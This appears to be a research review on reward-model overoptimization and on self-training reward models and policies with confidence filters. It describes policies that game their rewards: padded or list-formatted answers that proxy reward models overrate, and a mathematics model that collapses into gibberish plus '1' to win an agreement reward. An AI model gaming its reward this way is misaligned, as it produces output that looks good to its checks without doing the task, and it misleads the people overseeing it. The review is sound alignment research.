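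Yang and colleagues interpret how the gap changes over time rather than its size, because the gold judge may simply be stricter. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that this test alone can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes. However, the policy's responses also became less varied and more like templates late in training, which suggests that the cause is the policy rather than the gold judge.

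This study comes closest to counting individual errors because it reports how many criteria the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, which the table gives as a share of all criteria. The table also shows the effect of the study's remedy, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no criterion earns a reward every time.

| Test prompts | Criteria removed | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria only the training judge accepted |
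|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Late in training without the remedy, the training judge's average score was about 68 per cent on the medical prompts and 88 per cent on the science prompts. The gold judge would therefore have rejected roughly six in ten of the criteria that the training judge accepted on the medical prompts, and a little over four in ten on the science prompts. These fractions are analogous to the hacked share that Moya and colleagues defined. But the training judge gave only yes or no verdicts, so the figures do not show whether it was more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

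Removing criteria reduced the late decline, but the gold score still fell by 16.4 points in the science run, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed. The highest gold scores were about the same either way.

### Does disagreement mark the unreliable labels?

A filter based on agreement works only if the reward models disagree where they are wrong.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of whether reward models' confidence matches their accuracy. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a different random final layer and a different random half of the data. When they sorted the ensemble's predictions into ten groups by confidence, accuracy matched confidence reasonably well. However, they tested only on a fixed dataset, with pairs that no one had optimized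 against the models.

Disagreement between the copies was much less informative. To measure it against a known standard, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and used its probabilities to generate new labels. They then trained an ensemble on part of these labels and compared its errors with its disagreement. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs exactly by error. Using disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label gave no better reward model than choosing at random. They suspect that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

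### Penalizing disagreement during optimization

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reused the gold-reward design to test whether an ensemble could slow the growth of errors. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean. *Worst-case optimization* takes the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from the mean, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

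Suppose honest models would give the padded egg answer a score of 1, and a model that falls for the padding gives it 4. With λ = 0.5, the three rules produce these rewards:

| Models that fall for the padding | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Worst-case optimization removes the bonus for padding if even one of the five reward models doesn't give it. The uncertainty penalty depends on the variance between models, so it is the same whether one model or four give the bonus. If all five give it, none of the rules removes it.

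In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, gold reward did not decline under the two conservative rules, whether or not 25 per cent of labels were reversed. It did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. Final gold rewards were up to about 30 per cent higher than those of single proxies with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for distance from the starting policy eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered its gold reward.

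Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the five models during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, so the policy had moved towards responses on which the models disagreed, and a disagreement filter could have detected some of them. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent. Any exploits that survive training with the penalty are likely to be ones on which the models agree, so a disagreement filter applied afterwards would miss them.

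These experiments measure average gold reward and average disagreement, but not how often the models were wrong when they agreed. They also use random label errors, which are easier to deal with than a systematic bias among annotators.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) report less encouraging results with a similar setup. When they trained a policy against a single reward model, its gold reward rose early and then collapsed as the proxy reward climbed. Four-member ensembles using the same three rules generally scored below their proposed method, which merges several specialized parts into one model. Even that method's gold reward declined after its peak. The gold model learned from the same comparisons as the proxies, so it may share the proxies' errors and understate the decline.

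### Why different pretraining seeds help

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too alike. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. This let them compare *pretrain ensembles*, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members share one pretraining run.

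On ordinary test pairs the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed far more on outputs that one of them had selected. When one model chose the response it scored highest from several, models from the same pretraining run also scored that response highly, but models from other runs scored it much lower. Given 16 responses, two models from different runs gave their highest scores to different ones more than half the time. During reinforcement learning the models' scores for the policy's outputs agreed less and less, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

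Pretraining determines much of how a model represents text. Models from the same pretraining run therefore probably extend the same training comparisons to unfamiliar responses in similar ways and make the same errors on them. Changing the fine-tuning seed has little effect on this.

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the main evaluator and counted how often it preferred the selected summary to one from the unoptimized policy. With the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling won 85.3 per cent of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with a fine-tune ensemble and 90 per cent with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles averaged five scores. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator score ended up falling most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles.

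The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that the conservative rules clearly beat the mean under noisy labels. The disagreement may come from the data or the gold standards, which both differed between the two studies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and no artificial noise.

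The main evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking. A second evaluator, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Like the earlier studies, this one reports averages, so the higher win rates don't establish that a filter based on agreement would reject exploits.

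### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that, on a helpfulness task, the share of answers in list format rose to about half when policies were trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its five members. In the human data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers. On Reddit summaries, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the output and the longest stretch it shared with the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with little content can contain few errors.

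These changes occurred both when the policy trained against a pretrain ensemble, the more diverse kind, and when it trained against the individual members. Lists are not always worse than paragraphs, and the study did not count how many of these answers had a low gold reward. But the policy had moved far from anything in the human data, and the ensemble's members did not disagree enough to prevent this.

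When half of the answers are lists, about half of all random pairs contain one list and one plain answer. If all five models give lists a large bonus, these pairs behave as in the worked example where every model shares the exploit. The study does not establish how large the bonus was relative to ordinary differences in score.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the theory of confidence far from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where their models place that boundary slightly differently. Far from the boundary, the models may all extend the same trend, such as a slight preference for copying, and so agree on a wrong score.

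### Agreement among judges from different developers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers as judges. Judges from different developers might be expected to make more varied mistakes than reward models with different seeds. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct.

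The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective ensemble size, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. On pairs from RewardBench, the effective number was 2.0. Majority voting was right on 72.0 per cent of items in the main task, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

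Kohli's data also give accuracy by level of agreement:

| Votes of the nine judges | Items | Correct majority verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 319 | 290 | 91% |
| Divided | 681 | 430 | 63% |

Keeping only unanimous verdicts would have raised accuracy from 72 to 91 per cent, so agreement is a useful signal on fixed data. This counts against the claim. The signal is still much weaker than it looks, because nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item, whereas these nine were all wrong on 29 of the 1,000 items.

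On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the errors also leaned towards one answer, with 51 per cent being mistaken verdicts of "contradiction". A policy rewarded by such a panel could in principle learn to write text that triggers this mistake. Nobody had optimized the items in Kohli's test against the panel, so the 91 per cent is an estimate for ordinary material and probably an upper limit for the outputs of a policy trained against it.

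Disagreement between reward models can also help developers find exploits before the policy does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses it to search for responses that fool a reward model, then trains the model on them. This should remove exploits that fool some models and not others, but the method does not count exploits at each confidence level. Like the filter, it also misses responses that fool every model, because the search selects for disagreement. Such training may leave far fewer exploits, but a larger share of them would be ones that every model rewards.

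## Experiments: models retrained on their own confident labels

Whether self-training exposes a reward model's errors depends on where the unlabelled data come from. Many developers collect response pairs once, have a reward model label them, and retrain it on the labels it is confident of. The responses don't change in reaction to the labels, so no optimization pushes them toward the model's mistakes, and this kind of retraining has mostly improved reward models. In other experiments, a policy trains on labels taken from its own answers, so each update changes the answers that produce the next labels. Accuracy has risen at first in these experiments, but in some runs it later collapsed.

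### A reward model labels a fixed pool

He and colleagues got their best results with Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They gathered about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets, hid the labels on all but a sixteenth of them, and trained the model on the pairs that were still labelled. They then ran three rounds of self-training with a confidence threshold of 0.8. According to their appendix, every round started from the original language model, but in their pseudocode each round continues from the previous round's weights. If the appendix is right, an error could pass from one round to the next only through the model's own labels.

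The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. Chat and Chat Hard are two of its four categories, and the average covers all four.

| Training data | Share of the unlabelled pool that passed the filter | Chat | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43,750 human labels | – | 96.1 | 40.8 | 68.8 |
| The same plus pseudo-labels, round 1 | 8% | 97.8 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 38% | 96.7 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
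| Round 3 | 47% | 98.3 | 59.2 | 84.2 |
| 700,000 human labels | – | 98.6 | 65.4 | 86.2 |

A model trained on a quarter of the human labels, with no pseudo-labels, averaged 83.7. On this benchmark, the three rounds therefore helped about as much as quadrupling the number of human labels.

The threshold stayed at 0.8, but the filter admitted about one unlabelled pair in thirteen in the first round and almost half in the third, because Llama3-8B's confidence grew. Wider score gaps would have this effect even if the model learned nothing. The model's accuracy also rose, though, so at least part of the extra confidence was justified.

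He and colleagues checked calibration only for a smaller model, Gemma-2B. After training on human labels alone, it was underconfident, and most of its probabilities for the correct label were close to one half. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy much better. They credit the confidence filter, but a simpler explanation is that training towards outright wins raises confidence, which improves calibration in an underconfident model but would worsen it in an overconfident one. They do not name the data behind their calibration curves, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a policy had optimized those responses against Gemma-2B.

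They also tested whether self-training made the reward model's labels better for training a language model. The Gemma-2B reward model labelled the pool before and after self-training, and they trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemma-2B language model on each set of labels. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, GPT-4 rated the pretrained model 1.41 out of 10, the copy trained on the earlier labels 1.76, and the copy trained on the later labels 2.29, so all three were weak. More importantly for the claim about reward exploits, the trained models never wrote responses for the reward model to label, so no exploit could feed back into its training.

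### A bias that may have grown

PairRM, one of the models He et al. retrained, got worse in a category that matters for padding. It is a small reward model, with 400 million parameters, that could already rank responses, and they retrained it only on its own confident labels for a different set of pairs.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM at the start | 90.2 | 53.3 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
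| Round 1 | 93.0 | 43.2 | 84.1 | 68.7 |
| Round 2 | 92.5 | 38.4 | 86.5 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 91.5 | 43.0 | 88.9 | 70.1 |

The average rose by 12 points because of a very large gain in Safety, but accuracy on Chat Hard fell by 10 points, from slightly above chance to clearly below it. He et al. attribute a similar drop in Gemma-2B to the lengths of the correct answers. A preference for long answers helps in Chat and hurts in Chat Hard, and a small model may be unable to do well in both categories.

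PairRM's decline is also consistent with retraining having entrenched an exploitable bias. If PairRM is most confident when one answer is much longer, a confidence filter will mostly keep pairs whose labels were decided by length, and retraining on them will strengthen the preference for length. He and colleagues did not compare response lengths in the kept and discarded pairs, which would be a simple way to check this inference.

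Their other two models both lost accuracy on Chat Hard while training on human labels, before self-training began. Gemma-2B fell from 50 to 36 per cent, and three rounds of self-training left it almost unchanged. Llama3-8B fell from 53 to 41 per cent, but self-training raised it to 59. Human labels alone can therefore produce the length bias, and self-training can reduce it. PairRM was the only one of the three models with no human comparisons in its training mix. Theory predicts more trouble in that case because nothing opposes the growth of score gaps, but PairRM also differed from the others in size, design and training data.

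### Adding votes and written reasons

Later methods filter on more than one sign of reliability. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a justification before giving its verdict. They first taught a second model to justify any preference label it receives, using about 40,500 examples with written reasons. That model then wrote reasons for a million human-labelled pairs, and the reward model trained on the result. Next came three rounds of self-training, each on 500,000 new unlabelled examples. In each round the reward model chose the winners, the second model wrote the justifications, and the reward model trained on both.

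Wang and colleagues used three safeguards against wrong labels. They ran the reward model several times on each pair and took the majority verdict, discarded verdicts below a confidence threshold, and removed justifications that were too long, malformed or unrelated to the verdict. Majority voting protects against random errors but not against a preference that the model shows every time. Checking the justifications doesn't catch such a preference either, because a second model writes them to support whatever label it receives. If the reward model prefers the padded egg answer, the second model will explain why that answer is better, and a fluent explanation will pass the check. The reward model then learns both the wrong verdict and an argument for it.

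To choose among several candidate justifications z for a pair s with label l, the method computes

score = − log P(z | s, l) / log P(z).

Suppose two candidate justifications both have a log probability of −40 given the pair and the label. The first is specific to this pair, and its log probability without that context is −100, so it scores −0.4. The second uses stock phrases that would suit almost any pair, and its log probability without the context is −50, so it scores −0.8 and the first is chosen. The rule favours specific justifications over generic ones, but it doesn't test whether the label is correct.

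Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, GRAM-R² scored 10.1 points higher on the RM-Bench benchmark than an ordinary reward model that outputs a number, and 6.9 points higher than an ordinary one that generates its verdict as text. These gains come from the whole method, including the reasons added to a million human-labelled pairs, so they don't isolate the effect of the confident pseudo-labels. As in the experiments of He and colleagues, the self-training stage doesn't train a policy against the reward model.

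*ConsistRM* labels pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, without using the human labels as training targets. A judging model gives eight verdicts on each pair, scoring −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The average of these verdicts is added to the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the pseudo-label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the second response, their average is +0.25. If the earlier labels were −1, −1 and +1, their average is −0.33. The sum is −0.08, so the pseudo-label favours the first response even though most of the current verdicts favour the second. If the sum is exactly zero, the pair earns no reward.

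The accuracy of these labels rose from 80.3 per cent to 91.5 per cent over 320 steps as the model trained on them. Using human labels to remove the remaining wrong ones barely changed the average across five benchmarks, which went from 73.5 to 73.3. On fixed pairs, a model can train on labels its own judgments agree on without magnifying its mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may do little harm.

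However, the method did use human labels to prepare the data. Its developers removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, because such pairs were too easy to teach it anything. Any remaining pair with unanimous verdicts in that check was therefore one the model got wrong all eight times. The accuracy figures also describe the harder part of the dataset, so they don't show how reliable unanimity is in general.

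*ConsistRM* also tried rewarding confidence directly. The full method gives a small bonus to written critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. When the bonus went instead to critiques whose last 128 words or word fragments had the highest probability, the average on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.4. The paper attributes the drop to reward hacking, with the model becoming confident in wrong text. Its results support a weaker conclusion, because the average with no critique bonus was 66.7, only 1.3 points higher than with the confidence bonus. The paper also did not measure whether the confident text was wrong more often.

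### Labelling what the current policy does

*LEASE* lies between the two arrangements. It trains simulated robots from recorded movements and only 100 labelled comparisons. A learned simulator predicts how the robot's state changes after each action, and the policy being trained acts inside it to produce pairs of movement sequences. Three reward models label each pair by averaging their probabilities. The filter keeps a pair if the average exceeds 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the three probabilities differ little. The reward models then retrain while the policy continues to learn, so the reward models affect the unlabelled data.

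Policies trained with the confidence filter scored on average 5.6 per cent higher on the walking and running tasks than policies trained with every pseudo-label. Without the filter, the reward models' predictions shrank into a narrow range and became less accurate than those of models trained without pseudo-labels. This is evidence against the idea that confidence filters are generally harmful when a policy supplies the data.

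The policy had little opportunity to find exploits, though, because it learned from a fixed set of recordings, using algorithms designed to keep it close to the recorded behaviour. *LEASE* reports that the more cautious of its two algorithms produced a narrower range of movements, on which the reward models disagreed less.

They also measured how accurate the labels were with each part of the filter, on three tasks in which a simulated hand uses a pen, a door or a hammer:

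| Filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Small disagreement only | 85.1% |
| High confidence only | 86.0% |
| Both | 87.4% |

Filtering by confidence alone raised accuracy by 0.6 points, about as much as the results varied between runs, and slightly lowered it on the pen task. Using both conditions raised accuracy by 2 points. The comparison used existing preference data with known answers, not movements the policy produced in the simulator, so it can't show whether the filter kept more or fewer exploits among the policy's own outputs.

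The error rate can understate the damage from wrong labels, because a wrong label distorts the training loss more when the model is more confident in it. *LEASE* proves that wrong labels shift the loss by at most the share of wrong labels times the largest possible loss, and argues that filtering reduces both. In a Bradley-Terry model, the shift from one wrong label can be calculated exactly. If the model labels a pair with confidence c, its loss is −ln c on that label and −ln(1 − c) on the true, opposite label. The difference, ln(c / (1 − c)), is the score gap between the two outputs.

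At a threshold of 0.95, the score gap for each kept label is at least 2.94. If 12.6 per cent of the kept labels are wrong, they shift the average loss by at least 0.126 × 2.94 = 0.37. Without a filter, 14.6 per cent are wrong, and their gaps would have to average more than 2.5 to shift the loss as much. Their average is probably smaller, because wrong labels in an unfiltered set usually include many near-ties. A filter can therefore reduce the share of wrong labels and still leave the training objective further from the true one. This calculation treats the three reward models as one and applies only before retraining begins. It also leaves out the benefit of correct confident labels, and that benefit is probably why the filter helped in practice.

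### A policy trained on its own votes

A policy affects its training labels most directly when they come from its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, write 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the *majority-vote label*. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise, and these rewards were used immediately for reinforcement learning. No step used the problems' correct answers.

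The idea depends on the majority answer being right more often than a single attempt, which was true of the untrained model on the test problems. Training on the majority answers for two of the three problem sets raised accuracy on new competition problems about as much as training on the correct answers did. Peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's.

On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder competition problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward jumped towards its maximum and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1. All 32 solutions agreed, so all earned the full reward.

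Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for their reward, which depends on agreement, not correctness. They saw a similar collapse when they trained for more than two passes through one of the easier datasets, and when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on DAPO.

Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. In a vote over 32 samples, the wrong answer wins about 59 per cent of the time and the right one about 33 per cent, and the rest are ties. If training then moves the two shares to 50 and 30 per cent, the wrong answer wins about 88 per cent of the time. Training on the wrong answer makes it more likely to win the next vote and raises its vote share, which serves as the confidence.

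The reinforcement learning rule determines when this push is strongest. It credits each solution with its own reward minus the average reward of the other 31. If m solutions match the majority, each of them gets a credit of (32 − m) / 31, and together they get

m × (32 − m) / 31.

The total is 8.3 when half the solutions agree, 5.0 when 26 agree, and 0 when all 32 do. The model therefore learns nothing from a unanimous label, whether it is right or wrong. Most of the damage happens before a wrong answer becomes unanimous. Keeping only problems with a high vote share could slow the spread of wrong answers by skipping contested votes, but it would not correct a wrong answer that was already unanimous.

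After the collapse, a filter on vote share would be useless. Every label would have a confidence of 100 per cent, and every label would be wrong except on problems whose answer happened to be 1. The inequality in the claim could no longer apply, because no labels would fall below the threshold. The claim could be tested on the rise before the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues report only averages for that period. Their training problems have known answers, so anyone repeating the experiment could run this test by counting the wrong labels at each level of agreement.

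### What delayed the collapse

Three changes kept accuracy high, and two of them help to locate the cause. In one, Shafayat and colleagues collected majority-vote labels from the model once, before training it, and used those labels throughout. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as high as with labels that kept changing. The stored labels came from the same model and voting rule, so they must have contained plenty of wrong majorities. Ordinary label errors are therefore not enough to explain the collapse. The essential difference is that the policy could not change the stored labels by changing its answers.

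The success of *ConsistRM* fits this explanation. Its judging model could also have earned a perfect reward by always choosing the first response, but it did not, and it became less sensitive to response order. In the reward calculation, each pair's earlier labels counted as much as the current verdicts and were harder to change. Removing those labels caused a larger drop than removing any other component, about 3 points on average. However, *ConsistRM* used fairly short training, so its results are only loosely comparable to those from 1,200 steps on DAPO.

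In another variant, the policy trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose these problems either by how often the untrained model was right or by how large its majority was. Choosing by majority size needs no correct answers and is effectively a confidence filter. With either method, the model trained for three passes without collapsing and reached an accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on correct answers for the whole set.

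This is the best evidence among these experiments that a confidence filter can help a policy that trains on its own labels. But the filter ran only once, on answers from the untrained model, before any training had rewarded agreement, so the model's confidence still reflected its knowledge. The reward also quickly settled near 0.9, which suggests that the model had little left to learn from these problems and therefore little to exploit. Shafayat and colleagues say that collapse could still follow with more training.

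The third change was to stop training early, using 1 per cent of the problems and their correct answers to find when accuracy peaked. This small sample was enough because accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same step.

They also trained the model directly on a test set, the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, without giving it the answers. For almost every problem, the model's solutions converged on a single answer to that problem, but accuracy did not fall. They suggest that with so few problems, the model settles on an answer to each and training then stops changing it, whereas training on a constant supply of new problems rewards a shortcut that works on all of them. By the same reasoning, if the majority answer to a problem was wrong at the start, the model would usually keep giving a wrong answer, with full confidence.

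### Checking the votes with a program

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct wrong majority answers while keeping the voting. Across three sets of mathematics problems, they found that the share of wrong majority answers rose sharply with difficulty, which agrees with the collapse on the harder DAPO problems.

In their method, a second language model reads each solution and turns its reasoning into a short program. A computer runs the program, and the solution counts as verified if the program's output matches its answer. A verified solution gets ω votes (omega, a number chosen in advance) where an unverified one gets a single vote. Suppose the right answer has r votes, v of them verified, and the wrong answer has w votes, u of them verified. If v is larger than u, the right answer wins when

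ω > 1 + (w − r) / (v − u).

For instance, if a wrong answer leads by 40 votes to 20, but 15 of the right solutions and only 2 of the wrong ones pass the check, any ω above 2.54 reverses the result. If the wrong solutions pass as often as the right ones, no value of ω can reverse it. This could happen when a solution misreads the problem, because the program follows the solution's reasoning and may repeat the mistake.

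Liao and colleagues compared plain and weighted voting on the test problems themselves, without revealing the answers. For Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model above, the percentages of correct solutions were:

| Problems | Before training | Plain majority votes | Votes weighted by the program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| AMC (competition) | 28.6 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
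| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |

Weighted voting beat plain voting in all fifteen comparisons across five language models. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but the 5-point gain on AIME was not. Training with plain voting also did much better than no training, so false majorities limited the benefit of self-training here but did not cancel it.

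The AIME figures allow a rough estimate of how often confident labels are wrong. If this model gave nearly the same answer every time after training, as the larger one did in the test by Shafayat and colleagues, then an accuracy of 15.8 per cent means that about 84 per cent of its near-unanimous answers were wrong. With weighted voting, the share would be about 79 per cent. Liao and colleagues did not sort the answers by their confidence before training, so it is unclear whether the wrong ones were already the most confident.

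### Where votes and reward models differ

Training a policy on votes resembles self-training a reward model, because in both cases training raises the number that sets the confidence in the next label. The stored-label experiment shows that this feedback, in which the policy influences its own labels, can cause a collapse that fixed labels of similar quality do not.

But votes are much easier to exploit. A solution's reward depends on the other solutions in its batch, so any answer gets a perfect score if the policy repeats it often enough. A reward model scores the content of a response, so gibberish followed by the number 1 won't necessarily score well. To exploit it, a policy has to find something that the reward model overrates, and the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point makes that harder. In the voting experiments, this penalty was weak enough for the policy to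 stop writing sensible text altogether.

Score gaps and votes also behave in opposite ways once an exploit has spread. A bonus shared by every response cancels out of the score gap, but when every response gives the same wrong answer, the vote is unanimous and every label passes the filter. The collapse on DAPO therefore can't be used to estimate what a confidence filter on score gaps would do late in training.

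The voting rule never changes, so a model that returns to its starting weights also returns to its original votes. A reward model, however, keeps what it learned from earlier pseudo-labels in its weights. If it learns to score padded answers higher, it will still do so when it scores another policy, even one that has never written a padded answer. A wrong label accepted in one round can therefore affect the scores of responses written later.

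## Trials: weight resets, retraining and a few outside labels

Researchers have tried to stop wrong labels from doing lasting damage. Some remedies clear stored errors out of a model's weights, and others correct the labels or the scores. Because these remedies act at different points in the loop, one can work as intended while exploits still pass the filter.

### Confirmation bias

Networks that learn wrong labels are an old problem in image classification. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use *confirmation bias* to mean a network's tendency to overfit to wrong pseudo-labels, the labels it assigned itself, which makes it more certain of its errors and harder to correct. In one experiment, they gave a classifier the true labels of 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 and let it label more than 44,000 others, updating those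 labels after every pass through the data. Its certainty about the pictures it got wrong rose sharply during training, and it ended up misclassifying 52 per cent of a separate set of pictures.

Confidence grew even though the pseudo-labels were the network's own probabilities rather than hard labels. In theory, training a model on labels that match its outputs doesn't change it. The growth may have come from another term in the loss, which pushes each prediction towards a single class.

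With so few true labels, a training batch of 100 pictures contained about one labelled picture on average. Arazo and colleagues tried a minimum of 16 per batch, which repeats the same labelled pictures more often. They also tried *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two pictures with their labels blended in the same proportion, and which tends to lower confidence. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified:

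| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without either measure | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

The minimum helped a lot when true labels were scarce, but very little when there were 4,000. With 500 labels, raising it to 64 pictures per batch increased the error again, from 13.7 to 19.4 per cent.

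A developer could apply the same rule to a reward model at no cost, by fixing the share of human comparisons in each batch. The rule works in image classification because the true labels contradict the wrong pseudo-labels, but human comparisons contradict an exploit only if annotators tended to reject the feature behind it. If padded answers won most of the human comparisons, repeating those comparisons more often trains the reward model to score padded answers higher.

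### Restarting the weights

*Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2021) takes the more drastic step of discarding the trained weights and restarting the network before each round of self-training, so that only the labels pass from one round to the next. It also replaces the fixed confidence threshold. According to *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023), it starts with the most confident few per cent of pseudo-labels and raises that share each round until it has used all the unlabelled data.

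Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues report 94.91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 true labels, and 68.87 per cent on the much larger ImageNet dataset with a tenth of its labels. They call the restarts one of two key factors, but these figures do not isolate the restarts' contribution from the rest of the method. Arazo and colleagues reached about 94.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the same number of labels and no restarts, so restarts are not essential on that task.

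The difference is wider on a harder task, locating body joints in photographs. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for doing this. On one dataset, with true labels for 5 per cent of the pictures, a network trained on those labels alone scored 40.2. Plain pseudo-labelling lowered the score to 37.4, and Curriculum Labeling raised it to 61.3. Here too, Curriculum Labeling differs from plain pseudo-labelling in its selection rule as well as its restarts.

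A percentile rule admits the same number of pairs however wide the score gaps become, whereas with the fixed threshold that He and colleagues used, far more pairs passed as their reward model became more confident. But a percentile rule still selects the pairs with the widest gaps first, so in the early rounds it favours the same exploits as a threshold would.

In *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints*, Rejmund and Lemasson (2026) use full restarts to train a network that calibrates a nuclear physics detector, which measures the energy of ions, without any labelled measurements. They start from a rough guess of the ions' average charge and run eight rounds of pseudo-labelling, resetting every trainable parameter after each round to keep early wrong labels from persisting in the weights and reinforcing themselves. The error spiked at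 each reset but quickly fell again. The final error was 0.198 units of charge, compared with 0.177 for a specialized network trained with supervision, and three different starting guesses led to calibrations within 0.5 per cent of one another.

Their evaluation varies the starting guess but not the resets, so it does not show what the resets added. Their labels also have an independent check that a reward model's labels lack. Atomic mass numbers are whole numbers, and the procedure corrects each batch of labels until the masses they imply are close to whole numbers, so a restarted network learns from partly checked labels.

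### What a restart leaves in place

Resetting a reward model's weights does not remove a bias that comes from its training data. Suppose 3,000 human comparisons match a padded answer against an equally good plain one, and the padded answer wins 73 per cent of them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives padding a bonus of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. The loop then adds 10,000 pseudo-labels on similar pairs, and the padded answer wins every time. Padding has now won 12,190 of 13,000 comparisons, and the best-fitting bonus is ln(12,190 / 810), or about 2.7. The best-fitting bonus is the same after a reset because it depends only on the training data.

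The restart may even make the old labels count for more at first, because a label has a smaller gradient when the model already gives it a high probability. A label to which the old model gave a probability of 94 per cent has a gradient of only 0.06 on that model, compared with 0.5 on a restarted model that scores the two responses equally.

If the developers also delete the pseudo-labels, the bonus falls back to 1.0, but the model loses whatever the correct pseudo-labels taught it. In the worked example with 1 per cent exploits, lowering the bonus from 4 to 1 greatly reduced the share of kept labels that wrongly favoured an exploit, but that share was still about three times the share among the discarded labels. A full reset can therefore make the effect much weaker without ending it, because the model relearns part of the bonus from the human comparisons.

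A weight reset also doesn't stop the policy from searching for exploits. At best, it returns the reward model to its state before the loop began. Gao and colleagues found that policies exploit even reward models that have never trained on a pseudo-label.

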